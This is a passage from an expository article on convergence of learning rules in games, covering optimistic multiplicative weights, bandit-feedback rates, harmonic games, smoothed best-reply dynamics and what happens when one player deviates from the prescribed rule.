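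The private rule needs to know what its own proposals would have earned against the others' proposals, which nobody has played. In games where payoffs come from pairs of players, this can be worked out from

uₜ = t × ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁)

where ūₜ is the payoff the player sees for an action and uₜ is the missing one. Suppose the opponent's private rule in matching pennies proposes 50% heads and then 30%, so the opponent plays 50% and then 40%. The matcher sees heads earn 0 and then −0.2, and computes 2 × (−0.2) − 0 = −0.4, which is exactly what heads earns against 30%. Private learning therefore proceeds as if the players had played the proposals, and actual play equals its running average.

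With OMWU as the private rule, two players with two actions each, and payoffs between 0 and 1, neither player can gain more than about 2.8/K by switching strategy in any round K. This bound doesn't depend on the equilibrium. In the game with θ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.0006 after 5,000 rounds, whereas under OMWU alone a player may still be able to gain over 0.4 at that point. With d actions, the bound grows only as ln d.

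When players see only the payoff of the action they took, they must first estimate the payoffs of their other actions. Cai and colleagues have players hold each strategy fixed for a batch of rounds, with batches growing longer over time, which gives a convergence rate of about K^(−1/5). *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that when players have only this feedback and don't know each other's payoffs, no rule can guarantee a rate better than K^(−1/4) for the last iterate in zero-sum games, and that an existing algorithm can be adapted to reach this rate. The average of the players' strategies can converge faster, at K^(−1/2). The last iterate is slower because, as play nears equilibrium, the actions in use earn nearly the same payoff, so each round reveals less about which is better.

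### Harmonic games

In a harmonic game, the gains from all possible single-player switches, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight, sum to zero at every profile of pure actions. In matching pennies, for example, one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. Every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions is harmonic, but harmonic games can have more players and payoffs that don't sum to a constant. Harmonic games are the counterpart of potential games, and every game splits into a potential part and a harmonic part.

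*No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) proves that in continuous time, play under a family of rules that includes the replicator dynamics keeps returning close to where it started in every harmonic game. According to *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025), any amount of noise ends this recurrence, and the expected divergence from equilibrium grows without limit.

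Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that optimistic learning converges to a Nash equilibrium at a linear rate in these games if the game meets a regularity condition. A linear rate means that the distance to equilibrium stays below a bound that shrinks by a fixed fraction each round. When payoffs come from interactions between pairs of players, the condition always holds, and the plain rule moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

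The theorem also identifies the equilibrium that play reaches. Suppose three players in a circle each choose heads or tails, and each wants to match the player behind and differ from the player ahead. Any profile in which all three have the same probability of heads is an equilibrium. Under OMWU with a common learning rate, the sum of their log-odds never changes, so players who start at 60%, 70% and 80% all end at about 70.7%.

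The proof requires a learning rate η of at most 1/880, and the divergence falls by a fraction of order η² per round. Halving the divergence therefore takes hundreds of thousands of rounds even in favourable cases. The matching pennies calculation suggests that much larger learning rates work in simple games.

### Mixed equilibria that smoothed play can reach

Outside these classes, some mixed equilibria still attract learners and others repel them. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) studies a rule in which each player moves a fraction η of the way towards a smoothed best reply each round. With softmax smoothing, the rest points are the QREs at exploration rate T.

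As in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof, the eigenvalues near a mixed equilibrium sum to zero before smoothing, so some disturbance grows unless they are all purely imaginary. In So and Ma's definition, an equilibrium is uniformly stable if the eigenvalues stay purely imaginary however each player's response is rescaled. If this condition also holds at all nearby profiles, smoothed play that starts close enough converges for every T, provided η is small enough. If an equilibrium isn't uniformly stable, some forms of smoothing make nearby rest points unstable at every η once T is low enough.

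Less smoothing puts the rest point nearer to the Nash equilibrium but makes the dynamics less stable. In matching pennies, play near 50/50 converges only if

η < 2T²/(1 + T²)

which is 0.4 at T = 0.5 and about 0.02 at T = 0.1. Reducing T by a factor of five thus requires steps twenty times smaller. In general the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/T² while the error falls in proportion to T, so the error shrinks as 1/√K.

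So and Ma also prove that if an equilibrium and all nearby profiles are uniformly stable, no nearby joint move makes every player better off, ignoring payoffs that don't affect a player's own choice. When two players each earn 1 for choosing the same side of a coin, the 50/50 mix fails this test, because both gain by leaning towards heads together. Learners who explore little move away from this mix and earn more.

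### When one player uses a different rule

These convergence results all assume that every player follows a prescribed learning rule, but some allow more variation between players than others. Anagnostides and colleagues let players use different optimistic rules and forecasting methods, as long as each player's learning satisfies the regret bound. In the harmonic-game theorem, players may have different learning rates and forms of smoothing, but they must all be optimistic or all use a related method that takes a trial step before the real one. In So and Ma's result, players may smooth differently but must use the same η and T.

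One player using plain MWU is enough to undo the damping. In matching pennies, if the matcher uses OMWU and the opponent uses MWU, both at η = 0.1, the loop around 50/50 grows by about 0.005% a round, whereas it shrinks by 0.5% when both use OMWU. At η = 0.4, the loop with one MWU player grows by 1.7% a round.

Playing the running average has the strictest requirements, because the formula for the missing payoffs is correct only if everyone else also plays a running average and began in the same round. Cai and colleagues suggest a safeguard for a player who suspects otherwise. The player tracks their own regret, which stays below a known level of order ln K if everyone complies, and switches to a standard learning rule if it rises higher. The player's regret per round still goes to zero against any opponent, but play may cycle after the switch.
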